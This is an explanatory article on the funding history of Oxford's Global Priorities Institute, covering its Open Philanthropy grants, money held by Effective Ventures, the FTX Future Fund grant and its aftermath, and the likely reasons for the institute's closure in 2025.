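# How the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford was funded

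## The institute, its donors and its place in Oxford

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that ran from early 2018 to the end of July 2025. Its researchers, who came from philosophy, economics and later psychology, studied how a person or organisation with limited resources can do the most good. Private donors, many of them with ties to the effective altruism movement, supplied most of its money. Oxford employed the staff and housed the institute in its Faculty of Philosophy.

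The institute called its subject global priorities research, meaning academic work on which uses of limited resources would do the most good, judged impartially. Much of it was theoretical. Michelle Hutchinson, who did the administrative work of setting up the institute, gave an example in Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris's *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (2017), a podcast interview from the months before it opened. Her example was how saving one life from malaria today compares with averting a pandemic centuries from now. The answer depends partly on whether the person saved goes on to have children, and so on how the rescue changes the size of every later generation.

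GPI's founders also wanted academics elsewhere to take up such questions. According to its closing page, the institute hosted 20 academic workshops, two lecture series in honour of the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study. The institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that it had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021.

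The institute's founding director was the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Eva Vivalt, an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded her. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that she wanted more empirical economics, since the institute's economists had so far worked mainly on theory, and that the institute was trying to expand into psychology. She later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, one of the institute's researchers, became acting director.

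### The movement and its funders

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that GPI aimed to be at least the beginnings of the movement's academic wing, and an early plan used the name "Institute for Effective Altruism". The founders dropped that name partly because they wanted to study what governments should do with their resources as well as what individuals should do, and partly because they wanted a name that could last a hundred years even if the young movement changed its own. Hutchinson said the university was quite happy with the change.

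Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) chose it as its main research focus during its first year. GPI's annual report for 2018–19 summarizes a stronger version, which holds that in a wide range of decisions, the best option is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long run. If that is right, people making such decisions can often ignore the shorter-run effects. In the 2018–19 academic year, every GPI researcher had at least one project centrally related to longtermism.

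Four funders recur in GPI's history. One is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and recommend them, which is why Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* page describes a grant that "the Open Philanthropy Project recommended".

Effective Ventures is an Oxford charity that housed many effective altruism projects and held funds for GPI. It was called the Centre for Effective Altruism until August 2022. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) described GPI as an affiliated organisation that had a similar mission, shared an office with the charity and had at times received grants from it.

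The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund stopped work in November 2022, when the exchange collapsed.

### How a donor-funded centre works inside Oxford

Oxford required every centre to sit inside a faculty, so a donor's money alone was not enough to open one. GPI joined the Faculty of Philosophy, and the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* announced that it would work closely with the Department of Economics. Hutchinson found economists hard to recruit because they wanted to be in an economics department, where a post would count for more in their careers. GPI's later economics posts therefore came with associate membership of the Department of Economics and a desk in its building.

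The institute had to be approved by about seven committees, and it took a little under two years to go from idea to opening. In the meantime, GPI was not an employer in its own right. Greaves was formally on the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an older centre in the same faculty. Hutchinson said in late 2017 that hiring was slow even when she had candidates and funds.

The university had to accept a gift, and the faculty then had to release it into the centre's account. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant to that institute, it took 308 emails to get the money into its account. Some of GPI's money avoided this route, including a 2023 grant for operating costs that Open Philanthropy recommended, which went through Effective Ventures instead of the university.

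The centre could ask for a post once the money was in place. Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that Oxford wanted the money for the entire contract before anyone could start. A five-year contract therefore needed five years of funding, and a permanent post needed an endowment large enough for the interest to pay the salary indefinitely, which she put at around £5 million. That is about twice Open Philanthropy's whole first grant. The grant was earmarked for three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) page. A charity outside the university could have given the same people open-ended contracts and promised to keep fundraising.

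Several layers of university administration then had to agree the pay and the wording of the advert. Hutchinson described strong pressure against new posts at this stage. Oxford already had permanent posts that were not fully funded, and the view inside the university was that fundraisers should finance those first.

The resulting jobs were ordinary Oxford jobs. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) job description *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* offered a full-time, four-year university post in the Faculty of Philosophy, on Oxford's grade 8 scale (£41,526 to £49,553 a year). The fellow would report to GPI's director, have no teaching duties, and spend at least half their time on GPI's research agenda, which the researchers set collectively. GPI's advert *Predoctoral Research Fellow Economics* (2020) offered a post lasting one or two years.

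Overheads are harder to establish, as Hutchinson also found. She described a flat infrastructure charge, which everyone paid, for things like libraries and administrative staff. The university also charged indirect costs, though only in some cases, equal to at least half of a researcher's salary and often nearly all of it. For a fellow at the bottom of grade 8, these indirect costs would come to between £21,000 and £42,000 a year. Neither Hutchinson nor GPI's annual report gave a figure for what, if anything, GPI's donors paid in indirect costs, though the amount makes a real difference to how much research their money bought.

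When a grant ran out, the contracts that depended on it normally ended too. The fellowship advert mentioned "a possibility of extension", but any extension would have needed new money. A centre without an endowment therefore had to raise money continually just to stay the same size. Oxford gave employees at risk of redundancy a letter that made them priority candidates for other university jobs, which could help a researcher stay at Oxford but did not help keep the centre going.

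### What Oxford paid for

The University of Oxford's announcement, *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), credited Open Philanthropy and two individual donors, Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria. In its 2018–19 annual report, the Global Priorities Institute listed £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors since its founding. It listed no money from Oxford, although it thanked the Faculty of Philosophy among those who had helped.

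Public research funders also played little part at the start. Hutchinson said the team had applied for academic grants and won some small ones, but had little success with large ones, partly, she thought, because they had written the applications quickly. She also had doubts about relying on academic funders, who might take a year to pay and often had firm views about what the research should be. Effective altruist donors wanted roughly the work that GPI wanted to do anyway, and she found their questions about its plans useful.

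Oxford's contribution seems to have been mostly in kind. It provided a legal employer, a faculty, libraries, an administration and some desk space, though donors may have paid for part of this through overheads. It also provided its name, which helped a good deal with recruitment. According to Hutchinson, some very talented researchers would work for GPI only because the job kept them in academia, since even a short spell outside it can end a person's chances of a top professorship.

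Every sum GPI reported in its first annual report came from outside the university. Oxford may still have contributed, because the annual report and the launch announcements do not state who paid Greaves's salary as director, whether Oxford waived any of its indirect costs, or what the faculty spent on administering the institute.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Events at GPI's neighbour, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), showed how much power this arrangement gave Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risk of extinction. It belonged to the same faculty as GPI and came to depend on the same donor, Open Philanthropy, which gave it a grant of £13.3 million in 2018. By Sandberg's account, the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Before the pandemic FHI had around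 40 staff.

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, called the final years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He wrote that a large part of the £13.3 million was never spent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped it.

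The university's own account is much shorter. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided as a result to close FHI. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue it. The statement did not mention the freeze. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement in reply. Bostrom told him that officials had given a more specific reason, which was that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

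Almost all the detail therefore comes from FHI's side and calls for some caution, but several of FHI's own people thought it was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI and the philosophers also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

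Donors could do little about any of this. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the approach was badly received. During the pandemic, another philanthropic funder offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's Covid-19 forecasting. The university found the grant too difficult administratively to accept, partly because the money would have been used to hire software engineers from outside, and the expansion never happened.

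In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to GPI, paid through the university, for hiring more research fellows. GPI was still growing in late 2021, while FHI, in the same faculty, was under its freeze. This is hard to reconcile with a general faculty policy against centres with effective altruist money. Ough suggests that GPI was "less zany than FHI and more academically legible", and its founders had planned for it to be legible to academics. They meant to judge the institute largely by its articles in top philosophy and economics journals, and they left fellows half their time for other research so that they could publish there.

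GPI stayed open for fifteen months after FHI closed. GPI's closing page gives no reason for the closure, and FHI's quarrel with the faculty is not evidence of why GPI closed.

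## Open Philanthropy's grants and money held by effective altruism charities

Open Philanthropy gave GPI more than any other known donor. It lists six awards to the institute between February 2018 and October 2023, totaling $17,626,434. Part of the money went to Oxford and part to Effective Ventures, the charity whose office GPI shared.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Route | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
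| February 2018 | $3,112,969 (£2,410,953) | Five years | Americans for Oxford | General support, including three research fellows and two operations staff |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | University of Oxford | General support, to hire more early-career research fellows |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 (£2,391,333) | Four years | University of Oxford | General support |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 (£2,005,206) | Two years | Not stated | General support |
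| February 2023 | $2,506,291 (£2,065,000) | Not stated | Effective Ventures | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 (£2,395,000) | Not stated | Effective Ventures and University of Oxford | Operational costs |

Americans for Oxford is a US charity that collects gifts for the university. The February 2018 figure includes an August 2019 supplement of unknown size, because Open Philanthropy published only the updated total. The October 2023 entry covers two grants, and Open Philanthropy did not say how much went by each route.

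GPI paid its staff in pounds, so comparing the grants in dollars can be misleading. The June 2021 and October 2023 grants differ by about $255,000 but were worth almost the same in sterling. The April 2020 grant is the only one of the six without a published sterling value. At the exchange rates of the other five, it would have been worth between £2.4 million and £2.9 million, bringing the total to roughly £14 million.

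### Award dates and spending

Several of Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI covered more than one year, so the award dates are a poor guide to what the institute had to spend in a given year. The only award in 2019 was the supplement, while awards in 2023 came to more than $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy planned to pay the 2018 grant in annual instalments over five years. The June 2021 grant ran for four years, which would take it to about the middle of 2025, and the August 2022 grant ran for two.

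Spread evenly over their terms, the 2018 grant comes to about £480,000 a year, the 2021 grant to about £600,000 and the 2022 grant to about £1 million. In the autumn of 2022 all three were probably running at once, at a combined rate of just over £2 million a year. The actual payments may have been less even.

Long grant terms suited Oxford because it wanted each contract funded in full before it began. A fellow who started a four-year post in late 2021 would still have been paid from 2021 funding in 2025.

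### How Open Philanthropy chose the amounts

Open Philanthropy's page on the 2018 grant names one investigator, Nick Beckstead, who later became a trustee of Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy described the grant as part of its "interest in supporting effective altruism" and listed what GPI planned to spend it on. The page contains no assessment of GPI's research or of the case against funding it.

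In 2020 the Committee for Effective Altruism Support took over the decision. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, but that the committee's "aggregated judgments" had determined the final figure. It did not explain on the page how it combined the members' judgments, name the members or give the range of their views. Combining judgments limits how far one enthusiastic or hostile member can move a grant, but it is less of a safeguard if the members all think alike.

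The pages for the later grants are even shorter and don't name an investigator or committee, but they show that Open Philanthropy changed how it classified the institute. Good Ventures described the June 2021 grant as part of work to grow the community of people researching humanity's long-run future. From August 2022, Open Philanthropy listed its support for GPI under global catastrophic risks, dangers such as pandemics that could seriously harm humanity as a whole. This may reflect Open Philanthropy reorganising its budget more than a new view of GPI, since the descriptions of the institute's research hardly changed.

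Open Philanthropy published little of its reasoning for any of the six grants. GPI's staff reviewed the 2018 and 2020 grant pages before publication, so these are agreed descriptions, not independent evaluations.

### The GPI fund at Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures kept money for GPI in a restricted fund, which a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor named. The charity's accounts show what came into and left the fund each year.

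| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Transfers | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £478,043 | £15,224 | None | £495,547 |
| 2021 | None | £182,340 | £721,892 out | −£408,685 |
| 2022 | None | £554,937 | None | −£963,622 |
| 2023 | £2,067,189 | £1,093,369 | £40,000 in | £50,199 |
| 2024 | £932,564 | £222,589 | None | £760,174 |
| 2025 | −£487,802 | £4,213 | None | £268,159 |

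The rows add up, apart from a £1 rounding difference between the 2022 and 2023 accounts.

The charity did not name the source of the £478,043 it received in the year to June 2020. Open Philanthropy made a supplementary grant in August 2019, during that year, but said it went through Americans for Oxford, so the £478,043 may well have come from someone else.

The fund then went into deficit because of an office move. During the year to June 2021, GPI and the Future of Humanity Institute moved into Trajan House on Mill Street in Oxford, also the charity's registered address. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), issued under the charity's old name, says that the move and refurbishment cost more than expected. The trustees expected "a major donor" to fill the gap in both institutes' funds within the following year.

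Most of that year's fall came from the transfer of £721,892, which the trustees did not explain separately. The charity moved £3,098,476 from restricted funds into its general funds that year, almost all of it from three funds: £2,230,484 from the Future of Humanity Institute's, £721,892 from GPI's and £146,090 from that of the Forethought Foundation, a project inside the charity. In the same year the charity added £1,916,411 of improvements to leased property. The transfers were probably contributions to fitting out the building. Charities record lasting building work as an asset, so these contributions would not appear as ordinary spending.

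Effective Ventures Foundation spent another £554,937 from its GPI fund in the year to June 2022, and no money came into the fund. That spending was about 13 times the £41,526 starting salary that Oxford advertised for a GPI senior research fellow. According to the charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for that year, GPI was still incurring its share of the rent and running costs at Trajan House. Oxford provided some desk space, but donors were paying a large sum for the institute's main office.

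The deficit of £963,622 meant that Effective Ventures Foundation had spent that much more on GPI than donors had given it for GPI, and was temporarily covering the difference. It did not mean that GPI had run out of money, and the foundation noted that GPI also held reserves at Oxford. The foundation's accounts do not show the size of those reserves, so they cannot be used to work out GPI's total funds at any date.

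The money to clear the fund's deficit came later than the trustees had expected. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for operational costs, and Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2023 records income of £2,067,189 in the GPI fund. The figures are so close that the grant almost certainly accounts for nearly all of that income. About 47% of the income went to clear the deficit, and spending of £1,093,369 during the year left about £10,000. Two other projects at the charity gave the fund £20,000 each, so it ended the year with about £50,000.

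Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant paid in large part for an office that GPI had moved into two years earlier, so the grants were not simply money for future work. The 2021 grant could still have been paying salaries in 2025.

The last two years are harder to interpret. Income of £932,564 in the year to June 2024 probably came from the October 2023 grants, part of which went through the charity. But Effective Ventures Foundation's *Notes to the Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) state that the charity recorded charges for central services as reductions in a fund's income. Actual receipts for 2024 may therefore have been higher, and that year's low spending figure may leave out some costs.

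The same practice explains how a fund can have negative income, as GPI's did in the year to June 2025, but it may not explain all of the £487,802. In 2024 the charity used a negative income entry of £107,022 to empty the fund of an inactive project, so some negative entries may represent money leaving the charity. The GPI fund still held £268,159 a month before the institute closed.

### The Forethought Foundation

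The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research had a mission close to GPI's. The philosopher William MacAskill directed it as a project within Effective Ventures. Forethought gave researchers grants, mentoring and chances to meet one another, and ran a fellowship in global priorities research. It also promoted effective altruism and longtermism to the public, which GPI's founders had not set out to do. Its largest project of this kind was MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published in 2022.

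Forethought spent £625,011 in the year to June 2021, of which £258,080 was grants, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The figure for the following year was £3,949,494, but much of the increase came from a change in the accounts, which covered only the British charity in 2021 and added its American affiliate in 2022. Effective Ventures Foundation later restated the 2022 figure for the British charity alone as about £1.96 million, roughly triple the 2021 figure.

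Marketing made up £1,660,504 of the larger figure, or about 42%. The accounts do not break this down by campaign, but promoting the book was one of Forethought's main aims for the year. The American affiliate paid some of the book's marketing costs. Grants also rose to £851,806. The British charity's spending on Forethought then fell to £1.73 million in the year to June 2023 and £599,532 the following year.

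There is no sign that Forethought passed money to GPI as an institution. The GPI fund had no income in the two years when Forethought's spending was rising, and the £40,000 of transfers in the year to June 2023 came from other projects. The larger institutional recipients that the charity named in 2021 and 2022 include several other universities, but not GPI or Oxford.

The accounts do not show whether Forethought supported anyone who worked at GPI. The charity as a whole made grants to 826 individuals in the year to June 2022 and did not name them. A researcher could have held a Forethought grant, none of which passed through GPI's fund.

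Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate grant of £278,488 (about $348,993) to Forethought for its work promoting academic research on global priorities. The grant page gives no date. This money is not part of GPI's total, but it means Open Philanthropy was funding the field's growth through more than one organisation.

### How much came from other donors

GPI's two named individual donors were Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, and its first annual report gave no separate figures for their donations. The academic grants GPI had won by the time it opened were small.

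The charity's accounts add little. The two gifts of £20,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, for a workshop it ran jointly with GPI, and from EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants with them. The Centre for Effective Altruism had once been the name of the whole charity, but by then it was the name of one project inside it. These gifts were not fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which provided about £39 million of the charity's £62 million income that year, according to Effective Ventures Foundation.

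When Vivalt was leaving as director, she objected to an outsider's reading of Open Philanthropy's website, writing that GPI's funding "was never as concentrated" as that reading suggested. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that grants could support activities many years ahead, and that the dates on the website did not match when GPI had applied for or received the money.

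The overlapping terms show that she was right about the dates. But timing affects how evenly the money arrived, not who paid over the institute's whole life. Her argument about who paid depends on the other funders, and she gave no figures for them.

GPI's first annual report listed £5.5 million in private money, of which Open Philanthropy had provided £2.5 million, or about 45%. Open Philanthropy gave most of its support later, awarding more than $14.5 million from April 2020 onwards.

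Open Philanthropy's exact share of GPI's lifetime income cannot be calculated from these figures, because that would require a full list of gifts paid to Oxford, and the charity's accounts cover only money that passed through the charity. A rough upper limit is about 82%, which assumes that Open Philanthropy paid all six grants in full (about £14 million) and that other private donors gave only the £3 million reported in 2019. Any later gifts from others, including money from the FTX Future Fund, would lower that share.

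There is no equally useful lower limit on Open Philanthropy's share. For it to have stayed at its early level of 45%, other donors would have had to give nearly £14 million more after the first annual report. Donations paid directly to Oxford would not appear in the charity's accounts, but there is no sign of other giving on that scale, and Open Philanthropy's share probably rose well above 45% as the institute grew.

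## The FTX grant, the 2022 collapse and the closure in 2025

In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed a grant of $1,215,800 (roughly £1 million) to GPI for hiring predoctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The grant was a little over half the size of the one Open Philanthropy awarded two months later. At Oxford's advertised starting salary for a senior research fellow, £1 million would pay one fellow for about 24 years, before pensions, employer's taxes and overheads.

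Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported for Reuters that the fund launched in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, so GPI's grant was worth less than 1% of the total. Nick Beckstead, a member of the fund's team, had been the investigator for Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to GPI, and Open Philanthropy also names him as the investigator for its June 2021 grant. FTX was therefore a second large donor to GPI, but its assessment of GPI's work was not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy's.

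FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and wrote that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments.

### What happened to GPI's grant

There is no public confirmation that GPI received, spent or returned the money. Grants listed on the fund's website had not necessarily been paid. Korbinian Kettnaker, whom Howcroft interviewed, began a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 expecting $158,000 from the fund. The money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, and he left on 1 February.

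The fund had paid other grantees. In June 2022, the same month as GPI's grant, it listed $492,119 for a project at the University of Toronto, and the university received that money. The fund may or may not have paid GPI's grant.

The FTX grant almost certainly did not pass through the fund that Effective Ventures held for GPI, because Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant accounts for nearly everything that fund received in the two years to June 2023. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* shows a separate, ring-fenced fund for the money the charity had received from FTX. The accounts don't break that fund down by intended recipient, so some of it could have been meant for GPI. But Oxford employed GPI's researchers, so the university was the obvious place to send money for hiring them.

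Oxford insisted on full funding in advance, which would have limited the damage if the grant never arrived. GPI would have lost posts it hoped to create, but nobody would have been working in them yet. The damage would have been worse if the money had arrived and GPI had hired people with it, because Oxford would have owed those researchers their salaries while facing a possible demand to return the grant.

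### Clawback and what other grantees did

When a company goes bankrupt, the people running its estate try to recover money for its creditors, partly through clawback, which means taking back some of what the company paid out before it failed. Howcroft explained that US law exposed payments to clawback if they were made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which in FTX's case meant from about 13 August 2022. The payment to GPI fell outside that period if the fund made it promptly in June, but inside it if the fund paid in the autumn, as it apparently planned to do for Kettnaker.

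Grants made before the 90-day period could still be reclaimed, because US law also lets an estate pursue gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing if the giver was insolvent or acting fraudulently. Prosecutors had accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers. FTX's estate had two years from the filing to bring claims, so grantees could not be sure they would keep the money until November 2024.

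On 5 February 2023 FTX's new management asked people who had received contributions to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it could sue those who did not. The statement did not mention the Future Fund by name. Mark Felger, a lawyer at the US firm Cozen O'Connor, told Howcroft that about a dozen of the fund's grantees had contacted him. Their grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, a range that includes GPI's grant. By April none of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait to see how the case developed.

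The University of Toronto acted sooner, saying three days after FTX's request that it was returning its grant in full (Reevely, 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*). The grant was for a platform that collects academics' forecasts of what new social programmes will achieve. Eva Vivalt, GPI's second director, was one of the project's lead researchers, but Toronto's decision is not evidence that Oxford did the same. Two other Canadian universities whose researchers had been awarded grants, Western and Ottawa, did not answer Reevely's questions about repayment.

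The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, received an FTX grant of $1.25 million, almost the same size as GPI's. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. It set the full amount aside and by 2024 had returned the grant to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

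ARC called this a fairly easy decision because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters willing to replace it. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. A grant for new researchers could easily have put GPI in that position, although GPI, like ARC, had another large donor.

### Effective Ventures and the shared office

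Effective Ventures had received much more from FTX than GPI had been promised. The FTX Foundation gave the charity £1,478,708 in the year to June 2022 and £2,766,546 in the year after. In December 2022 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures. The inquiry was still open when the trustees signed the accounts in March 2024.

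In November 2023 Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate for £3,340,021, and in return the estate gave up all its possible claims. The payment was about 79% of what the foundation had given over the two years. It was also more than the foundation gave from July 2022 onwards, which suggests that the charity's risk went well beyond the 90-day period.

GPI's fund did not pay for the settlement. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) had ring-fenced £3,580,291, enough to make the whole payment with £240,270 left over.

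GPI may still have paid some of the indirect costs. The charity's central professional fees rose from about £168,000 to £1.94 million in the year of the collapse, and it divided the cost of its core operations among the projects they supported. Spending from the GPI fund roughly doubled that year. Some of the increase could be GPI's share of legal and other professional costs, but the accounts do not break down the GPI figure, and the charity was also growing quickly for other reasons.

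Also in November 2023, the trustees decided to turn all of the charity's projects into independent organisations, which they expected to take one to two years. The charity would take on no new projects, and the trustees expected to wind it down in 2025 or later. In the accounts, the trustees do not give FTX as the reason for this decision.

GPI was part of Oxford, so it did not need a new legal home, but it could not continue for long without replacing the office and services it shared with the charity.

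The lease on Trajan House probably ended around October 2025, within a few months of GPI's closure. In its accounts, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) spread the cost of improvements to its leased buildings over the life of each lease, at £410,315 a year. In June 2023 it had £928,853 left to write off, which would take until around October 2025 at that rate. Most of these improvements date from the year of the move to Trajan House. This is an inference from an accounting charge, and leases can be renewed, but the summer of 2025 would have been a natural time for GPI to decide whether to commit to another office.

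### Funding after the collapse

Open Philanthropy increased its support for GPI the year after FTX collapsed, awarding it $5.58 million in 2023, more than in any earlier year. Part of this money cleared GPI's deficit at Effective Ventures, but even without that part, Open Philanthropy's support was largest in 2023. The increase over 2022 was more than twice the FTX grant.

As of July 2025, the latest award on Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GPI was from October 2023, 21 months earlier. The only longer gap was between the 2018 and 2020 awards, and Open Philanthropy added a supplement to the 2018 grant during that time.

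As she was leaving as director, Vivalt wrote that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously" and that this called for some different decisions "on the margin". She was replying to a suggestion that a shortage of money had led GPI to cut back its Global Priorities Fellowship, a programme for early-career researchers. She said GPI had done so mainly because the fellowship took up a great deal of researchers' time at one point in the year, and because it thought it could keep most of the benefit by running the programme less often and choosing fellows more selectively. She described saving money as a side benefit.

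The source of the fellows' funding gives her account some support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Current job openings* page, they spent four weeks in Oxford on stipends from the Forethought Foundation, so cutting the programme back would have saved GPI staff time and some running costs, but not the stipends. In April 2025, three months before the institute closed, the page still included a promise of another fellowship that year. Either the decision to close came late or nobody had updated the page.

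GPI's main donor was also becoming more selective. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy said it would therefore apply a higher bar to some future recommendations, and gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as an example of work Good Ventures did not plan to fund. GPI's philosophers and psychologists had been publishing on that subject, but they also worked on many others, and neither organisation named GPI as an affected grantee. Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again by October 2025, about two months after GPI closed.

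GPI seems to have been looking for money elsewhere in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a process in which advisers recommend grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to make. One spreadsheet of results from its 2024 round listed $252,000 in general support for GPI, payable to Oxford. But as of May 2025, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) did not list GPI.

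The fund warned that some recommended grants might not happen if they proved difficult or slow to arrange. It also said that others might be added to the list later, so GPI's absence from it does not prove that Tallinn never paid. The $252,000 was about 8% of what Open Philanthropy had awarded in October 2023, and could have paid for a post or two but not for the whole institute.

### Why GPI closed

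With no reason in the Global Priorities Institute's closing notice, any explanation has to rest on dates and circumstances.

Losing the FTX grant is unlikely to have caused GPI's closure on its own. Even if GPI had received the money and later had to return all of it, the repayment would have been less than half of the £2,395,000 that Open Philanthropy awarded in October 2023. The FTX estate's period for bringing claims also ended more than eight months before GPI closed. The loss of the Future Fund as a donor probably mattered more, because it left GPI with no second donor of similar size to turn to when Open Philanthropy's awards stopped.

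The Open Philanthropy grants with published terms had all run out by about the middle of 2025, and GPI closed at the end of July. It would have needed new money well before then to offer anyone another long post. The timing is consistent with GPI's long grants ending without a large replacement.

The dates do not show who made the decision. Open Philanthropy may have turned down a request for funding, or GPI may have chosen to close and not asked. The 2024 recommendation for a grant from Tallinn suggests that GPI was still seeking support that year, though a grant for general support could also have helped it close in an orderly way. GPI's fund at Effective Ventures still held money a month before the closure.

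There is less evidence that Oxford forced GPI to close. Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, GPI did not publicly complain about the faculty. Open Philanthropy also routed part of its October 2023 support for GPI through the university, about when the faculty was deciding to end the other institute's contracts, so it evidently still expected Oxford to accept money for GPI. But the university could have changed its mind over the next two years, and people who hope to keep working at Oxford have reasons to keep a disagreement private.

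Uncertainty about leadership may have contributed. As incoming director, Vivalt wrote that she would be back in Toronto in the autumn to meet her teaching obligations, and after she left, GPI had only an acting director. This would have made it harder to raise several million pounds for new multi-year contracts, because donors would not have known who would be running the institute in two years. There is no direct evidence that this put off any donor.

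Vivalt also came to think that GPI would have most of its effect through researchers at other institutions. She described its economics and psychology groups as "stubs" and wrote that most of the work GPI supported in those fields happened elsewhere, which she took as a sign that the field had matured. She was arguing for workshops and a wider network, not for closing the institute, but her argument makes a large permanent staff in Oxford look less necessary and may have made closing easier to accept.

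The most plausible explanation for the closure is that GPI's long grants ran out with no large replacement while it had no permanent director. This is an inference, and a public statement from GPI, Oxford or Open Philanthropy could easily prove it wrong.

### Where the people and research went

GPI's closing notice lists 14 placements for junior economists who had been through the predoctoral programme, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Oxford. These placements cover the programme's whole life, so they are not a list of where people went when the institute closed. The notice does not give new posts for the philosophers, psychologists and more senior economists.

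The Global Priorities Institute does not seem to have closed for lack of research. Its closing page lists 19 psychology publications, 14 of them dated 2025, and several philosophy papers were still due to appear in journals. *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves and two other GPI researchers, also came out in 2025.

No single organisation clearly took over GPI's programme. The Forethought Foundation had the most similar mission, but by 2023 it was moving into research on artificial intelligence. GPI left its research agendas online for others to use and wrote that "a community of interested researchers" would continue many of its lines of work. It also kept a mailing list open for news of any project that might carry on its mission.

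## Whether reliance on these donors limited academic independence

Even without telling anyone what to write, GPI's donors might have affected which questions its researchers studied, whom it hired, what conclusions it published, or what critics left unsaid for fear of losing money. Critics have raised all four worries, but mostly about effective altruism in general.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the academic study of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, arguing that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), which describes the paper's reception, names Open Philanthropy but not GPI. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous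 critic who warned, two months before FTX collapsed, that the effective altruism movement as a whole relied on very rich donors and that this created potential conflicts with its mission.

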